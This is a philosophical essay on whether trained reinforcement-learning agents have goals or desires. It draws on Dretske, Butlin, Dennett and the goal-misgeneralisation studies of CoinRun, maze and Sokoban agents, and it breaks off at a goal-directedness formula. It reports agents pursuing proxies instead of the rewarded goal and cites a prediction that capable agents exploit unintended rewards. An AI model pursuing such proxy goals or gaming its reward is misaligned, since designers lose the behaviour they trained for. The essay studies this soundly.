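On most of the marks of a motivational state, the goal-conditioned robot does as well as anything built so far in the corridor. An obvious objection is that the goal isn't the robot's own, because a user types it in. *Generalizing Across Multi-Objective Reward Functions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists as an advantage that a user can enter a goal the system may never have met in training. Entering a goal this way seems more like giving the robot an instruction than giving it a desire.

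The driver, though, goes to the address because of other desires, such as wanting the fare, and he could hear the address and refuse. Nothing in the robot corresponds to this, because receiving a goal and pursuing it are the same event. It is simpler to say that g itself plays the part of the desire than to say that g is information about what the user wants and that the trained weights contain a general desire to do what the user wants. That general desire would make a difference only if the robot sometimes registered an instruction and did not act on it, and the plain goal-conditioned robot never does.

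An outside origin does not disqualify a desire either. Advertising can make a person want a car, and evolution made her want sugar. These are her desires because of what they do in her, regardless of their source. In hindsight experience replay, the training program often picks the goal for each episode at random, without an instructor. People who call an implanted desire alien may mean that its owner would reject it on reflection. That is a fair objection in the case of people, but it concerns thick agency, and the robot can neither reject nor endorse g.

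A better reason for doubt is where the robot's goal is stored. The fifth mark was that the state lasts until the system meets the condition or something displaces the state. In the usual set-up, an outside program makes the goal persist by feeding the same g into the network at every step. An engineer could store the goal in a register inside the robot instead, and the robot would make exactly the same moves. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that a system's agency can be measured only relative to a frame of reference. The choice of boundary does seem to matter here, because the network has a lasting goal only when the program that feeds it is counted as part of the system. Neither boundary is wrong, but anyone who says that "the robot" wants to reach cell 4 should mean the larger system.

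Without an input for g, this larger system has nothing to pursue, whereas a person still wants things like breakfast when nobody has given her instructions. The robot's weights enable it to reach any cell but encode no preference among them, so all its goals come from the input unless training has given it others. Butlin regards reinforcement learning as a process that gives rise to goals. If he is right, a system might have goals that depend on what it learned rather than on what someone typed in.

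## How a history of learning can give a system goals

The corridor robot goes right from cell 1 because of the numbers it has stored, and it stored them because of the walks it made in training. So far we have looked for motives in the numbers. On another view, a system's aims depend on how it came to behave as it does, which for this robot means its training walks. Two robots with identical parts might therefore have different aims. Fred Dretske gave this view its best-known form, and Butlin has adapted it to machine learning.

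### Two ways to explain a behaviour

Dretske distinguishes between the triggering cause of a behavior, which sets it off, and the structuring cause, which explains why the system has the connections that produce it. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, illustrate the distinction with a thermostat that someone has wired to a garage door. On a warm day, the heat bends a metal strip, which closes a circuit and starts the motor that opens the door. The rise in temperature is the triggering cause. The structuring cause is the reason the thermostat was wired to the door and not the furnace. The owner might have found that opening the door cools the house, or wanted to let the dog out in warm weather. In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, Dretske uses the example of a computer, where moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement,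 and the hardware and programming are its structuring causes.

The owner's beliefs and desires explain why the garage door is wired as it is, so the example doesn't explain where beliefs and desires come from. Dretske wanted a case in which nobody does the wiring, and he found one in learning from reward. A rat gets food if it presses a lever while a light is on. Some state in its brain already occurs when the light is on, but at first that state doesn't make the rat press. After enough rewards, it does, because it occurs when the light is on. A state that occurred under other conditions would not have helped the rat get food. According to Dretske, the state thereby acquires the function of indicating the light and comes to represent it.

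As Butlin sets out the theory, an output of type B can be an action only if:

1. internal states of some type R correlate with a feature E of the environment;
2. the system learns to produce B when it is in an R-state;
3. it learns this partly because R-states correlate with E.

A particular output is then an action if an R-state causes it through the connection that learning established. Suppose a bird pecks at various things, and its visual system enters a certain state whenever red pellets are in view. If the pellets taste good, a connection forms between that state and pecking, and the bird comes to eat red pellets selectively. Dretske would say that the state is now the bird's belief that red pellets are in front of it, and that this belief governs its pecking.

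Dennett objected that it is unclear why learning has to make the connection, when evolution or a designer could make the same one. Butlin replies that without the learning requirement, thermostats would qualify, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. He admits that this reply is unsatisfying by itself, and adds that agents may need some independence from what their designers knew.

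Räz (2016) argues in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency* that an agent must control what it does, so the mechanism behind its actions must belong to it, and that it comes to own this mechanism by learning. He illustrates this with a simple RL program that has to block an attacker. The attacker shows an arrow before each move, and the program starts with no information about what the arrows mean. As it learns, control over its responses passes from its designers to the program. Räz accepts that on this view a newborn baby is not yet an agent. If newborns want milk, as seems likely, then wanting doesn't require agency in his sense.

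### A classifier that pursues nothing

AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. During training, it assigned probabilities to the categories for each picture, and the training program adjusted the network's weights to bring those probabilities closer to the correct label. Some pattern of activity in the network came to correlate with pictures of pandas and to cause the answer "panda", and the adjustments preserved the link between the pattern and the answer because the pattern correlated with pandas. AlexNet therefore meets all three of Dretske's conditions. Butlin takes this as a counterexample, because AlexNet isn't pursuing anything when it labels a panda.

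A defender of Dretske could accept that labelling a picture is a very thin kind of action, but then the theory would no longer help us tell which systems have goals.

AlexNet's answers have no effect on which picture comes next. The corridor robot gets no reward for moving from cell 1 to cell 2, yet training strengthens that move because it leads to a place from which the robot can reach the charger. The move has instrumental value, and Butlin builds his repair on this difference. On his "instrumental view", an entity is an agent if and only if:

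1. at least some of what it does depends selectively on its inputs, and a process that includes learning brought this about;
2. this process is sensitive to instrumental value, which means that information about which inputs follow which outputs influences it, and that its function is to promote a particular kind of feedback over whole episodes of interaction.

For a history of learning to give a system goals, the system must have learned its outputs *because* they were useful later. Learning outputs that merely happen to be useful later isn't enough. If an engineer programs a robot with the route through one maze, the robot takes useful steps but hasn't learned them.

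### Which learners count

Butlin applies the test to several of the methods described earlier.

| System | How later consequences affect what it does | Agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Updates pass credit for a reward back along the moves that led to it | Yes |
| R-Max | It learns where moves lead and searches ahead | Yes |
| Monte Carlo control | The total reward after each move depends on where the move led | Yes |
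| Bandit learner | Its choices don't change its situation | Generally not |
| Planner with a supplied model | It searches ahead but has learned nothing | No |
| RL system frozen after training | They shaped its policy while it was learning | Yes |

Monte Carlo control passes because the second condition doesn't require a system to represent where its moves lead.

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner chooses repeatedly between options that give random rewards and has to find the one with the highest average reward. Since the situation never changes, there is nothing instrumental to learn. The same seems true of a corridor robot with a discount factor (γ) of 0. It would learn to step from cell 3 onto the charger, because that step is rewarded immediately, but it would assign no value to moving from cell 2 to cell 3. Raising γ to 0.1 gives the move from cell 2 a value of 0.1 and apparently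 makes the robot an agent, which is a large difference in status for a small change in the robot.

Dretske's bird is a more awkward case because it resembles a bandit learner. Each peck brings an immediate reward, and what the bird sees next need not depend on whether it pecked. Butlin could reply that the bird's way of learning is sensitive to later consequences even when the task doesn't require it. But by that reasoning, a Q-learning program working on a bandit problem should count as an agent too. That would be compatible with his claim that systems for solving such problems are not "generally" agents.

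Butlin's verdict on planners is harder to accept. Suppose one robot fills in its R-Max tables by exploring the corridor, and an engineer types the same tables into another. Both search their tables and go right. Butlin denies that the second robot is an agent, arguing that planners have little autonomy. Yet a tourist who finds the station using someone else's map still wants to get there. She has learned many other things, including how to read maps, but it is hard to see why the robot would have to explore the corridor itself in order to want to reach the charger.

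Butlin considers a rival approach on which an agent is anything that can learn in the right way. An RL system would then be an agent before training, while it still moved at random, and would stop being one when engineers froze its weights. He prefers to start from actions, which are outputs with the right kind of causal history, so a system becomes an agent gradually, as learning comes to explain more of what it does.

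### Functions of parts and goals of systems

An agent's actions can succeed or fail, so an account of agency should explain what counts as success. Butlin begins with biological functions. Larry Wright proposed in 1973, roughly, that a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there. Hearts exist because pumping blood helped earlier animals to survive and reproduce, so pumping blood is their function. Christopher Boorse gave a counterexample in which gas leaking from a hose poisons anyone who comes to repair it. The leak persists because it poisons people, but poisoning people is not its function.

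The selected-effects theory, for which Butlin cites Justin Garson, avoids this result by tying biological functions to natural selection. Nicholas Shea adds learning from feedback as a second source of functions because learning, like natural selection, builds complex systems that reliably bring about outcomes in varying conditions. A leaking hose is not such a system. On Shea's view, the weights that make AlexNet answer "panda" have a function because training preserved them for that effect. They fail to perform that function when they cause the same answer to a picture of a badger.

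Functions of this sort belong to parts or features, but Butlin holds that goals belong to whole systems and arise in much more specific circumstances. The feedback must include both a reward and the next input. The system must store information about how its inputs relate to later feedback, and must change itself by rules that tend to increase its reward. We can then explain an output, such as the robot's step into cell 2, by how steps of that type contribute to reward over an episode. Because the whole robot moves through the episode, the goal belongs to the robot rather than to any weight inside it.

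This partly answers the worry that any standard for the robot's behaviour is really its engineer's. On this account, the robot's own history of learning sets the standard, and leaving by the door falls short of it. But the learning rule itself still gets its function from the engineer who designed it.

The account is less helpful about *what* the robot's goal is. Butlin describes actions as outputs selected for their contribution to greater cumulative reward, which suggests that every RL system has reward as its goal. This is compatible with Turner's argument that trained systems do not generally seek reward, because Butlin's goals are standards for judging what a system does. He says that he is not describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or for an animal's behaviour to be goal-directed as opposed to habitual. A new employee can be subject to a standard she has never read.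 Similarly, a robot could have a goal in this sense without any internal state that represents it, so such a goal is not yet a motivational state.

### The supervised copy

Suppose an engineer writes down which way the trained robot goes in each cell, and uses the list as labelled examples to train a second network by supervised learning. The second robot goes right in every cell, just as the first does. Butlin discusses copies of this kind and concludes that they are not agents, so on his account the second robot has no goal. Its moves do have instrumental value, and that value explains why they were on the list. But the process that trained the copy was insensitive to where the moves led, and would have taught it to walk into a wall just as readily. (His 2022 verdict that language models trained only to predict text are not agents rests on the same reasoning.)

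Sometimes the two robots also differ inside. The first stores 0.81 and 0.3, while the copy may store only "right". Lowering the 0.81 can redirect the first robot, but the copy has no such number to lower, so we could deny it a motive without mentioning its history. The history matters by itself only if the copy has the same internal workings as the original. Every intervention then gives the same result in both robots, and the same things guide their behaviour in the same way.

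The problem is more acute when engineers train one robot and load its weights into a hundred others. Butlin specifies that his claims concern particular implementations, not algorithms, and the other robots have never learned anything themselves. Yet it would be odd to say that only the original has a goal. He could say that the other robots' outputs still result from a process that includes the right kind of learning, although it took place in another machine. But the supervised copy's outputs also result, more indirectly, from the first robot's learning, and copying a file is no more sensitive to instrumental value than supervised learning is. The best remaining difference is that the file preserves the mechanism that learning shaped, whereas the list preserves only its behaviour. That seems a good reason to treat them differently, but it concerns what is inside the robots now rather than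 their history.

### Swampman

The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and creating, by chance, an exact physical duplicate of him, called Swampman. Swampman walks home, greets Davidson's friends and appears to remember them. If mental states owe their content to evolution and learning, then Swampman, who has no history of either, has no beliefs about those friends and no desire to go home. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey of philosophers who hope to explain the mind in scientific terms, which found that this case was the most important factor keeping them from accepting theories that base content on history.

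Butlin accepts that Swampman would not immediately be an agent. Millikan defends a similar verdict by appealing to the purpose of scientific categories. As *What really lives in the swamp* (Richmond, 2025) explains, she thinks members of a real kind resemble one another for a good reason, which is why we can learn about some of them by studying others. People resemble one another because they share an evolutionary history. Swampman resembles people only by accident, so on her view he belongs neither to *Homo sapiens* nor to the kind "thing with representations", and he can't be a counterexample to a theory about that kind.

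Richmond grants this but thinks the case can still be used to test explanations. Suppose a student believes that quantum mechanics depends on conscious observers. A teacher could ask her to imagine a universe without consciousness in which a physics laboratory pops into existence and an experiment runs. The theory would predict the results just as well, so consciousness contributes nothing to its explanations. The imagined laboratory doesn't have to be a real example of anything. Similarly, we can take away Davidson's history and ask which explanations of his behaviour still work.

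We can do the same with the robot. Imagine that a burst of radiation hits a blank memory chip and writes 0.81 and 0.3 in the right places. The robot goes right from cell 1 because 0.81 is larger, and it will leave by the door if someone lowers that number to 0.2. Dretske's triggering explanation, of why the robot makes its next move, is as good as before. We lose his structuring explanation, of why the larger number is attached to going right, since that is now just luck. Step 1 of the argument for motives is about what guides behaviour, not how the guide got there, so the lucky robot seems to have whatever motivational state the trained one has.

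Making motivation depend on history would also create a practical problem. The philosopher Rosa Cao notes that historical accounts fit uneasily with cognitive science, psychology and neuroscience, which posit representations freely. A researcher could measure every connection in a robot and still not know whether it wanted anything until she found its training records. Finding them would not change any of her predictions about what the robot would do next.

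One alternative is to look for goals in present behaviour. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) describes two signs of goal-directedness, persistence and plasticity. A dung beetle leaving a crowded pile of dung shows persistence when it finds a way out even if obstacles briefly force it back, and plasticity when it does so from any starting point in the pile. The supervised copy and the lucky robot could both show these signs. But a marble in a bowl also returns to the bottom after a knock and reaches it from any side, so the two signs need to be combined with an account of the mechanism that produces them.

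Butlin doubts that a system's present mechanisms are enough to explain agency. Neither AlexNet nor DQN does much reasoning before it produces an output, he argues, so an account based on immediate causes has trouble explaining why only DQN is an agent. But the two systems do differ in the present, since DQN's outputs vary with the reward its moves will bring, while AlexNet's vary with what is in the picture. Dretske or Millikan could answer that DQN's outputs are *estimates* of reward only because of how training produced them. If so, history determines what a motivational state is about, and a theory of motivation can't ignore it entirely. A state without the right history might still be able to guide behaviour.

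### Only living things?

On the accounts so far, a machine can acquire goals if it learns in the right way. Some philosophers think that no amount of learning would be enough, because only a living thing has motivation of its own. One version of this claim appeals to self-maintenance. An animal has to keep eating, breathing and repairing itself to go on existing, so some things are good or bad for it. Nothing is good or bad in this way for the corridor robot, because its existence doesn't depend on whether it takes the door.

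Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, argues from physics that motivation in living systems consists in increasing entropy within limits set by the system's structure. Entropy is roughly a measure of how varied and unpredictable a system's states are. The limits encode what the organism knows, and the variability makes it move. In a living thing, small random fluctuations can combine and influence what the whole organism does. A digital computer works only because its circuits suppress such fluctuations, so that a slightly high voltage still counts as a 1. Kiefer compares the computer to a sign made of flaming letters. The fire makes the letters visible but does not affect what they spell, and any other source of light would do. On this view, almost any physical trace can store knowledge, but desire requires a system whose thinking is inseparable from its physical activity.

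The theory is meant to explain why RL systems find ways to get reward that their designers never intended. Kiefer expects any sufficiently capable and well-informed RL agent to do this, because it could have no reason to do anything else. People also seek easy rewards, but they can change what drives them, for example by altering their habits or meditating. A simulated agent's current reward function determines how it can change its goals, and at some level the agent's program is fixed.

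The prediction about reward is doubtful for the reasons Turner gave. A robot that never pressed the reward button in training walks past it, and its stored values are all it needs to do so. The contrast with people is stronger, since the corridor robot can revise its values but not its learning rule. But it is unclear why physical noise should make the difference. The robot explores by making some moves at random, and it normally gets its random numbers from a program. If an engineer took them from electrical noise in the circuits instead, physical fluctuations would influence what the robot did, but it would not seem to want the charger any more than before. Kiefer regards such a swap as only a first step, because in living things the variability pervades the whole system. Such variability would make the robot more like an organism, but we would still need an argument that it would then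 have desires.

Kiefer also uses "life" very broadly. In his elemental sense, a fire is alive, and he doesn't rule out building living machines from hardware that computes with its own physical noise. His theory therefore excludes ordinary digital computers, but not all artefacts. The common-sense view that robots want nothing because they aren't alive gives the theory little support, since common sense doesn't count fires as alive either.

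In his 2026 talk, Butlin replied to the version of the claim that appeals to self-maintenance. Animals have pleasant and unpleasant experiences connected with events outside themselves, such as reproduction, which doesn't help keep the individual animal alive. Non-living systems can replicate the internal processes behind these experiences. He concludes that not being alive doesn't rule out conscious experiences, since they depend on internal features.

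The first step of the argument about experience also applies easily to motivation. A salmon that swims upriver to spawn and then dies is strongly motivated to do something that doesn't maintain it. A defender of the living-systems view could answer that reproduction maintains the species, but would then have to explain why the salmon's own motivation depends on a benefit to other fish. The argument has less force against Kiefer, who also denies that self-preservation is the essence of agency. He would say that a digital computer cannot replicate the relevant process at all.

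The last step is harder to apply to motives. To show that a non-living machine could have motives, the argument would need the premise that motives depend on internal features, but Butlin's account makes goals depend on history. He can consistently hold that experience depends on what is inside a system now and that goals depend on its past. It would follow that a machine that replicated every process inside the salmon would not have the salmon's goals unless it had also learned in the right way.

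## What trained agents turn out to pursue

Training may give a system a goal, but perhaps not the one its designers intended. The corridor robot's charger is at the right-hand end, so the robot would earn the same rewards whether it learned to seek the charger or the right-hand end. Moving the charger in a corridor of only four cells reveals little about which goal it learned. Researchers have made the same kind of change in more complex games, and some have also examined the internals of the trained networks.

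### The coin that moved

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few routes. The only reward was 10 for collecting the coin, which during training always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still ran and jumped skilfully to the end of the level but generally ignored the coin.

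In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. This differs from an ordinary failure, in which the agent gets stuck or dies. It also differs from the problem of a badly chosen reward, because CoinRun rewarded exactly what the designers wanted.

An agent's success rate can hide the problem, because anything that runs the length of a level will often bump into the coin. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent with this training got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The difference may come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

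"The end of the level" could still mean several things. To distinguish between two of these meanings, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. An agent trying to reach the wall should stop there, or come back after passing through. Their agent reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right through it every time, so "move right" describes its behaviour better than "get to the wall".

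Training with a reward for coins produced a policy that heads right, but the critic, which estimates value during training, gave its highest estimates when the agent was touching the wall. The presence of a coin made no discernible difference to those estimates. Predicting the policy's path from them would therefore give the wrong answer when the wall is permeable, even though learned values had looked like better candidates for motives than reward.

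The result rules out the simple account that the agent goes for coins wherever it sees them, but it leaves others open. Perhaps the agent pursues coins but doesn't recognise one in the middle of a level, where it doesn't expect to find one. Perhaps it pursues reward and has something like a false belief that reward lies to the right. These accounts combine different desires with different beliefs, but they all predict the same behaviour.

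"Move right" also fits poorly with the first mark of a motivational state, which requires a condition of the environment that either holds or does not. Being at the wall is such a condition, but moving right is an activity that reaching a particular place does not complete. The CoinRun policy may therefore have a habit rather than a goal, although the habit is flexible enough to get it over pits and past enemies.

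In another experiment, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When then offered a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Nothing in training had distinguished seeking yellow lines from seeking yellow things. The later choice therefore shows how the network extends its behaviour to new objects, but doesn't establish that it had one of these goals stored beforehand.

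A more varied training environment can change what the agent pursues. Langosco and colleagues found that misgeneralisation fell greatly when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level, and reports that the resulting agent could handle coins placed anywhere. An agent can therefore learn to pursue the coin itself if its training includes levels where going right isn't enough.

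An agent can also come to pursue something that was only a means to reward in training. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. When they reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, even though half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it was carrying.

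These results also separate two senses of "goal". Butlin's standard is cumulative reward, so on that account the CoinRun agent falls short of its own goal when it misses the coin. The sense that matters for motivation is what steers the agent's behaviour, and the coin does not steer it. Calling this "misgeneralisation" likewise judges the agent by a standard other than what steers it, in this case what its designers intended.

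### The cheese in the maze

The CoinRun agent's behaviour is consistent with several explanations, which is a reason to look inside such a network. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

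The researchers took about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner divide at some square, and used three measures of distance to predict which route the network would take. The predictions were right 82.4% of the time, whereas always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. The network was more likely to go to the cheese when the straight-line distance from the dividing square was short, even after the researchers allowed for the length of the walk.

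About halfway through its calculation, the network holds 128 grids of numbers, called channels. Each is 16 by 16 and corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels with high numbers at the position of the cheese. They then replaced the numbers in these channels with numbers from a different maze. The network's most likely move at the dividing square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place.

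Changing just one of the 32,768 numbers in all the channels could also redirect the network. Setting the number at some point in one cheese-tracking grid to 5.5 often sent the network to the matching part of the maze, past the real cheese. The edit was less effective for places far from the route to the top-right corner. Moving the actual cheese was more effective than any edit, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too.

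Mini and colleagues call the channels goal representations and describe their edits as using the network's "internal motivational API", or controls for its motives. Direction of fit suggests that the channels are more like beliefs. If someone moves the cheese, the channels change to match its new position, as the detective's record changes to match the basket. Writing a false position into them is like telling a hungry woman that there is food in the next room, which sends her there by changing what she believes rather than what she wants.

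A further experiment supports this reading. The researchers measured how the presence of cheese changed the network's activity, then subtracted that change while the network was running. The network became much less likely to go for the cheese, and they report that the effect was often equivalent to the network not perceiving the cheese. Doubling the change, by adding it again when cheese was present, did not make the network more likely to go for the cheese. If the change had measured the strength of a desire, one would expect doubling it to affect the network's behavior.

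Still, the channels do more than record the cheese's location. They resemble the nectar marks on the honeybee's map, which Millikan says both describe and direct, except that the network may register the cheese and go to the corner anyway. Where it goes depends on how the rest of the network uses the channels, and the experiments didn't isolate the deciding factor.

### The Sokoban player's plans

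The maze network recalculates everything at each step from the current picture alone. A network with memory could hold something more like an intention. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for one in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

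The agent's designers gave it no model of the game to search. It has three layers of memory, each with 32 numbers for every square of the board, and it updates them three times before each move. Earlier work showed that it plays better when given extra time before moving, which suggests planning but doesn't establish it. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does.

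The researchers began with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a particular fact from a network's internal numbers. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if ever, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The correct answers came from the agent's later moves. Probes given the agent's memory did far better than probes given only the board, so the memory contained information about moves the agent had yet to make.

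The decoded answers, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In some puzzles the agent first planned an obvious route that wouldn't work and then replaced it. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before acting, the arrows predicted better what it would eventually do.

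A state can predict behaviour without guiding it, so Bush and colleagues edited the agent's plans to see whether its behaviour changed. They built 200 puzzles in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push one box along a short or a long route. The agent normally took the short route. The researchers added the pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent took the long route and still solved the puzzle.

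| Edit to the agent's last layer of memory | Patterns from trained probes | Random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Walk the long way | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Push the box the long way | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Edits to the box's route in the first layer worked only 56.2% of the time, compared with 31.5% for random patterns. The evidence that the agent *evaluates* its plans is also weaker than the evidence that it follows them, because it consists mostly of examples in which the agent replaces a bad route with a better one.

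On the five marks, the two networks compare as follows.

| Mark of a motivational state | Cheese channels | Sokoban plans |
|---|---|---|
| About a condition that holds or fails | Yes: the cheese is here | Yes: a box will leave this square to the right |
| On a mismatch, the world changes and the state stays | No: the channels follow the cheese | Partly: the agent carries plans out, but replaces some |
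| Works with separate information about how things are | Yes: the walls and its own position | Yes: the walls, boxes and targets |
| Changing it alone redirects behaviour | Often | Usually |
| Lasts until met or displaced | Only while the picture shows cheese | Apparently, since memory carries it between moves |

The "partly" for Sokoban shouldn't count for much against the plans, since people also drop an intention to drive to work when they learn that the bridge is closed. The last entry is less certain than it looks, because the researchers reapplied the "never" pattern at every step, and the agent might otherwise have found the short route again.

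A more important limit is that these edits changed the agent's means but not its end. It took a longer route and still put every box on a target, which makes its plans look like intentions that serve a further goal. But the study didn't find or alter a state that represents the boxes being on the targets, and there may be no such state in the network. The aim could lie in how the network's weights generate and revise plans, much as the corridor robot's rule for choosing isn't one of its stored values.

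### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett's approach to the mind makes it less important to find an inner goal. He distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of nature, as when a geologist predicts an eruption. From the design stance, we rely on what it is designed to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven. From the intentional stance, we treat it as having beliefs and desires and expect it to act on them. If we know that Jamie wants to make guacamole and believes the shop sells avocados, we can predict which aisle she will visit without knowing anything about her neurons.

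Interpretivist views hold that whether a thing has mental states depends on whether this kind of interpretation works. Semler separates three versions in her thesis. On weak interpretivism, a thing has mental states if we *can* take the intentional stance towards it. Almost everything would then qualify, since one can always say that a volcano erupts because it wants to spew lava. On strong interpretivism, the stance must be necessary to explain the thing's behaviour. This could exclude people, because a complete account of someone's brain might in principle explain her actions without mentioning her desires. It would also make mental states depend on ignorance, so that a company could give its software a mind by keeping its workings secret. Semler prefers the moderate version, which requires the stance to be useful for explaining behaviour, and she takes this to be closest to Dennett's own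 view.

She thinks RL systems such as AlphaZero fail even the moderate test, because their training already explains what they do. Training has steered AlphaZero away from moves with low rewards, such as illegal ones, and towards moves that are likely to succeed. (AlphaZero's designers supplied the rules, so the example works better for strategy.) Describing AlphaZero in psychological terms may even mislead. A human opponent who tries to work out what AlphaZero is thinking, or hopes to lure it into a mistake, is likely to do worse than one who remembers that it is a program.

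CoinRun partly supports Semler. "It wants the coin" would have been a poor guide to the agent's behaviour, and we could have anticipated this by examining the training levels carefully. But nobody could tell from the facts about training whether the agent would stop at a permeable wall. To find out, the researchers had to hypothesize what it was aiming at and test the hypothesis. If they concluded that "it moves right", Semler can reasonably answer that this is a tendency, which we can describe without mentioning a mind.

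The Sokoban agent is a harder case for Semler. Its training history is the same in every puzzle, so we can't use that history to predict which box the agent is about to push where, but we can use its plan. The plan also gives a short explanation of a long series of moves, and lets us correctly predict what will happen if someone alters it. Semler accepts that mental states explain behaviour well if they provide a simpler explanation and accurate predictions across a wide range of altered circumstances. The Sokoban plans seem to meet this standard, at least for one agent in one game.

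Semler could say that reading a plan with a probe is just the design stance with better instruments. But a neuroscientist who read someone's intentions from a brain scan would also be taking the design stance, and the person would still have intentions. Semler herself cites the fallacy of denying that a piano can produce harmony because it is only hammers striking strings. A lower-level description isn't enough to rule out mental states, so her case against RL systems has to rest on the claim that the higher-level description adds too little, and in Sokoban it adds a good deal.

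Her other argument concerns representationalism, the view that mental states are internal representations of things. Most of it is about language models, but two of her points also apply to game-playing agents. One is that we can't infer what a system represents from what would help it do its job. If shortcuts are good enough, training will probably produce them, just as evolution gave us a single throat for food and air even though it sometimes makes us choke. CoinRun is a good example. In Sokoban, however, Bush and colleagues found the representations in the network and changed them, rather than inferring them from the task.

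Semler also argues that AI systems may lack the concepts that make up beliefs and desires, because they pick up correlations and miss the features that matter to us. An agent that learns "yellow" when its designers meant "yellow line" has learned the wrong concept, if it has a concept at all. She concedes that people also differ in their concepts, and that a blind person's concept of an apple is still a concept. So an odd way of classifying things is a stronger reason to be careful about saying what a system wants than to deny that it wants anything.

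She also warns against drawing large conclusions about a system's abilities from a few examples, and this warning applies to the Sokoban study too. Knowing which way a box will go is a very small part of what we expect of someone with beliefs and desires. If having any mental states requires broad patterns of ordinary reasoning, the agent has none. But functional definitions of motivation require only representations that work together to produce action, and by that standard her conclusion about existing RL systems is too sweeping.

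### Acting differently if the world were different

Interpretivism depends on the word "useful", which leaves a lot to the interpreter. Some computer scientists have tried to replace this criterion with a test that any two people could run and get the same answer. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose roughly that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently.

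In their example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares and can try to go left or right. The ground is icy, so the mouse moves the way it intends with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3. Suppose the ice gets worse, so that the mouse usually slides the opposite way, and the mouse is aware of the change. If it starts setting off to the left in order to slide right, its choice depends on where its movements take it. If it still sets off to the right, the goal of reaching the cheese never governed its choice.

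The test excludes things that have useful effects by accident. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. The test also excludes a thermostat on its own, because it would go on switching the heater on in a cold room even if someone had rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent.

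They reach the same conclusion about RL. In general, a frozen policy isn't an agent, because it won't change when its actions start to have different effects. The training process is an agent, because training in a different environment would have produced a different policy. Suppose someone crosses the wires in the corridor robot's motor, so that the command for "right" moves it left. In cell 1, the frozen robot would still issue the command for "right" and leave by the door. A robot that was still learning would eventually issue the opposite command and reach the charger.

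The causal test gives an odd result in CoinRun, where it counts the training process as an agent directed at the coin but doesn't count the frozen policy that plays the game as an agent at all. The training process responds to where the coin is, since a few randomly placed coins were enough to change the policy it produced. The frozen policy doesn't pursue the coin and runs past it.

This makes the test a poor guide to the motives of a trained network, though it is a good way to tell aimed effects from accidental ones. The amnesiac who wants lunch cannot learn anything lasting either, but she would pass the test because she will walk the other way if someone tells her that the café has moved. Nobody can tell the frozen corridor robot that its wires are crossed. Some frozen networks, though, can receive such information through their ordinary inputs. Bush and colleagues describe their Sokoban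 agent forming new plans in levels where walls appear and disappear. Strictly, the agent's policy stays the same, because the rule that links observations to moves hasn't changed, but in practice the agent responds to a change in what its moves will achieve.

### Measuring goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a numerical measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, whereas the causal test gives only a yes or no. The measure is based on Dennett's idea that we may ascribe a goal to a system to the extent that doing so helps to predict its behaviour.

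To score a system against a suspected goal, we first write the goal as a utility function U, which assigns a number to each outcome. We then imagine a range of pursuers of that goal, from hopeless to perfect, each behaving as randomly as its level of success allows. We pick the pursuer that best predicts what the system really does. The score is how much better it predicts than a model that chooses every action with equal probability. For an ordinary RL environment, this comes to

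MEG = max over β of E[ Σ ( log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

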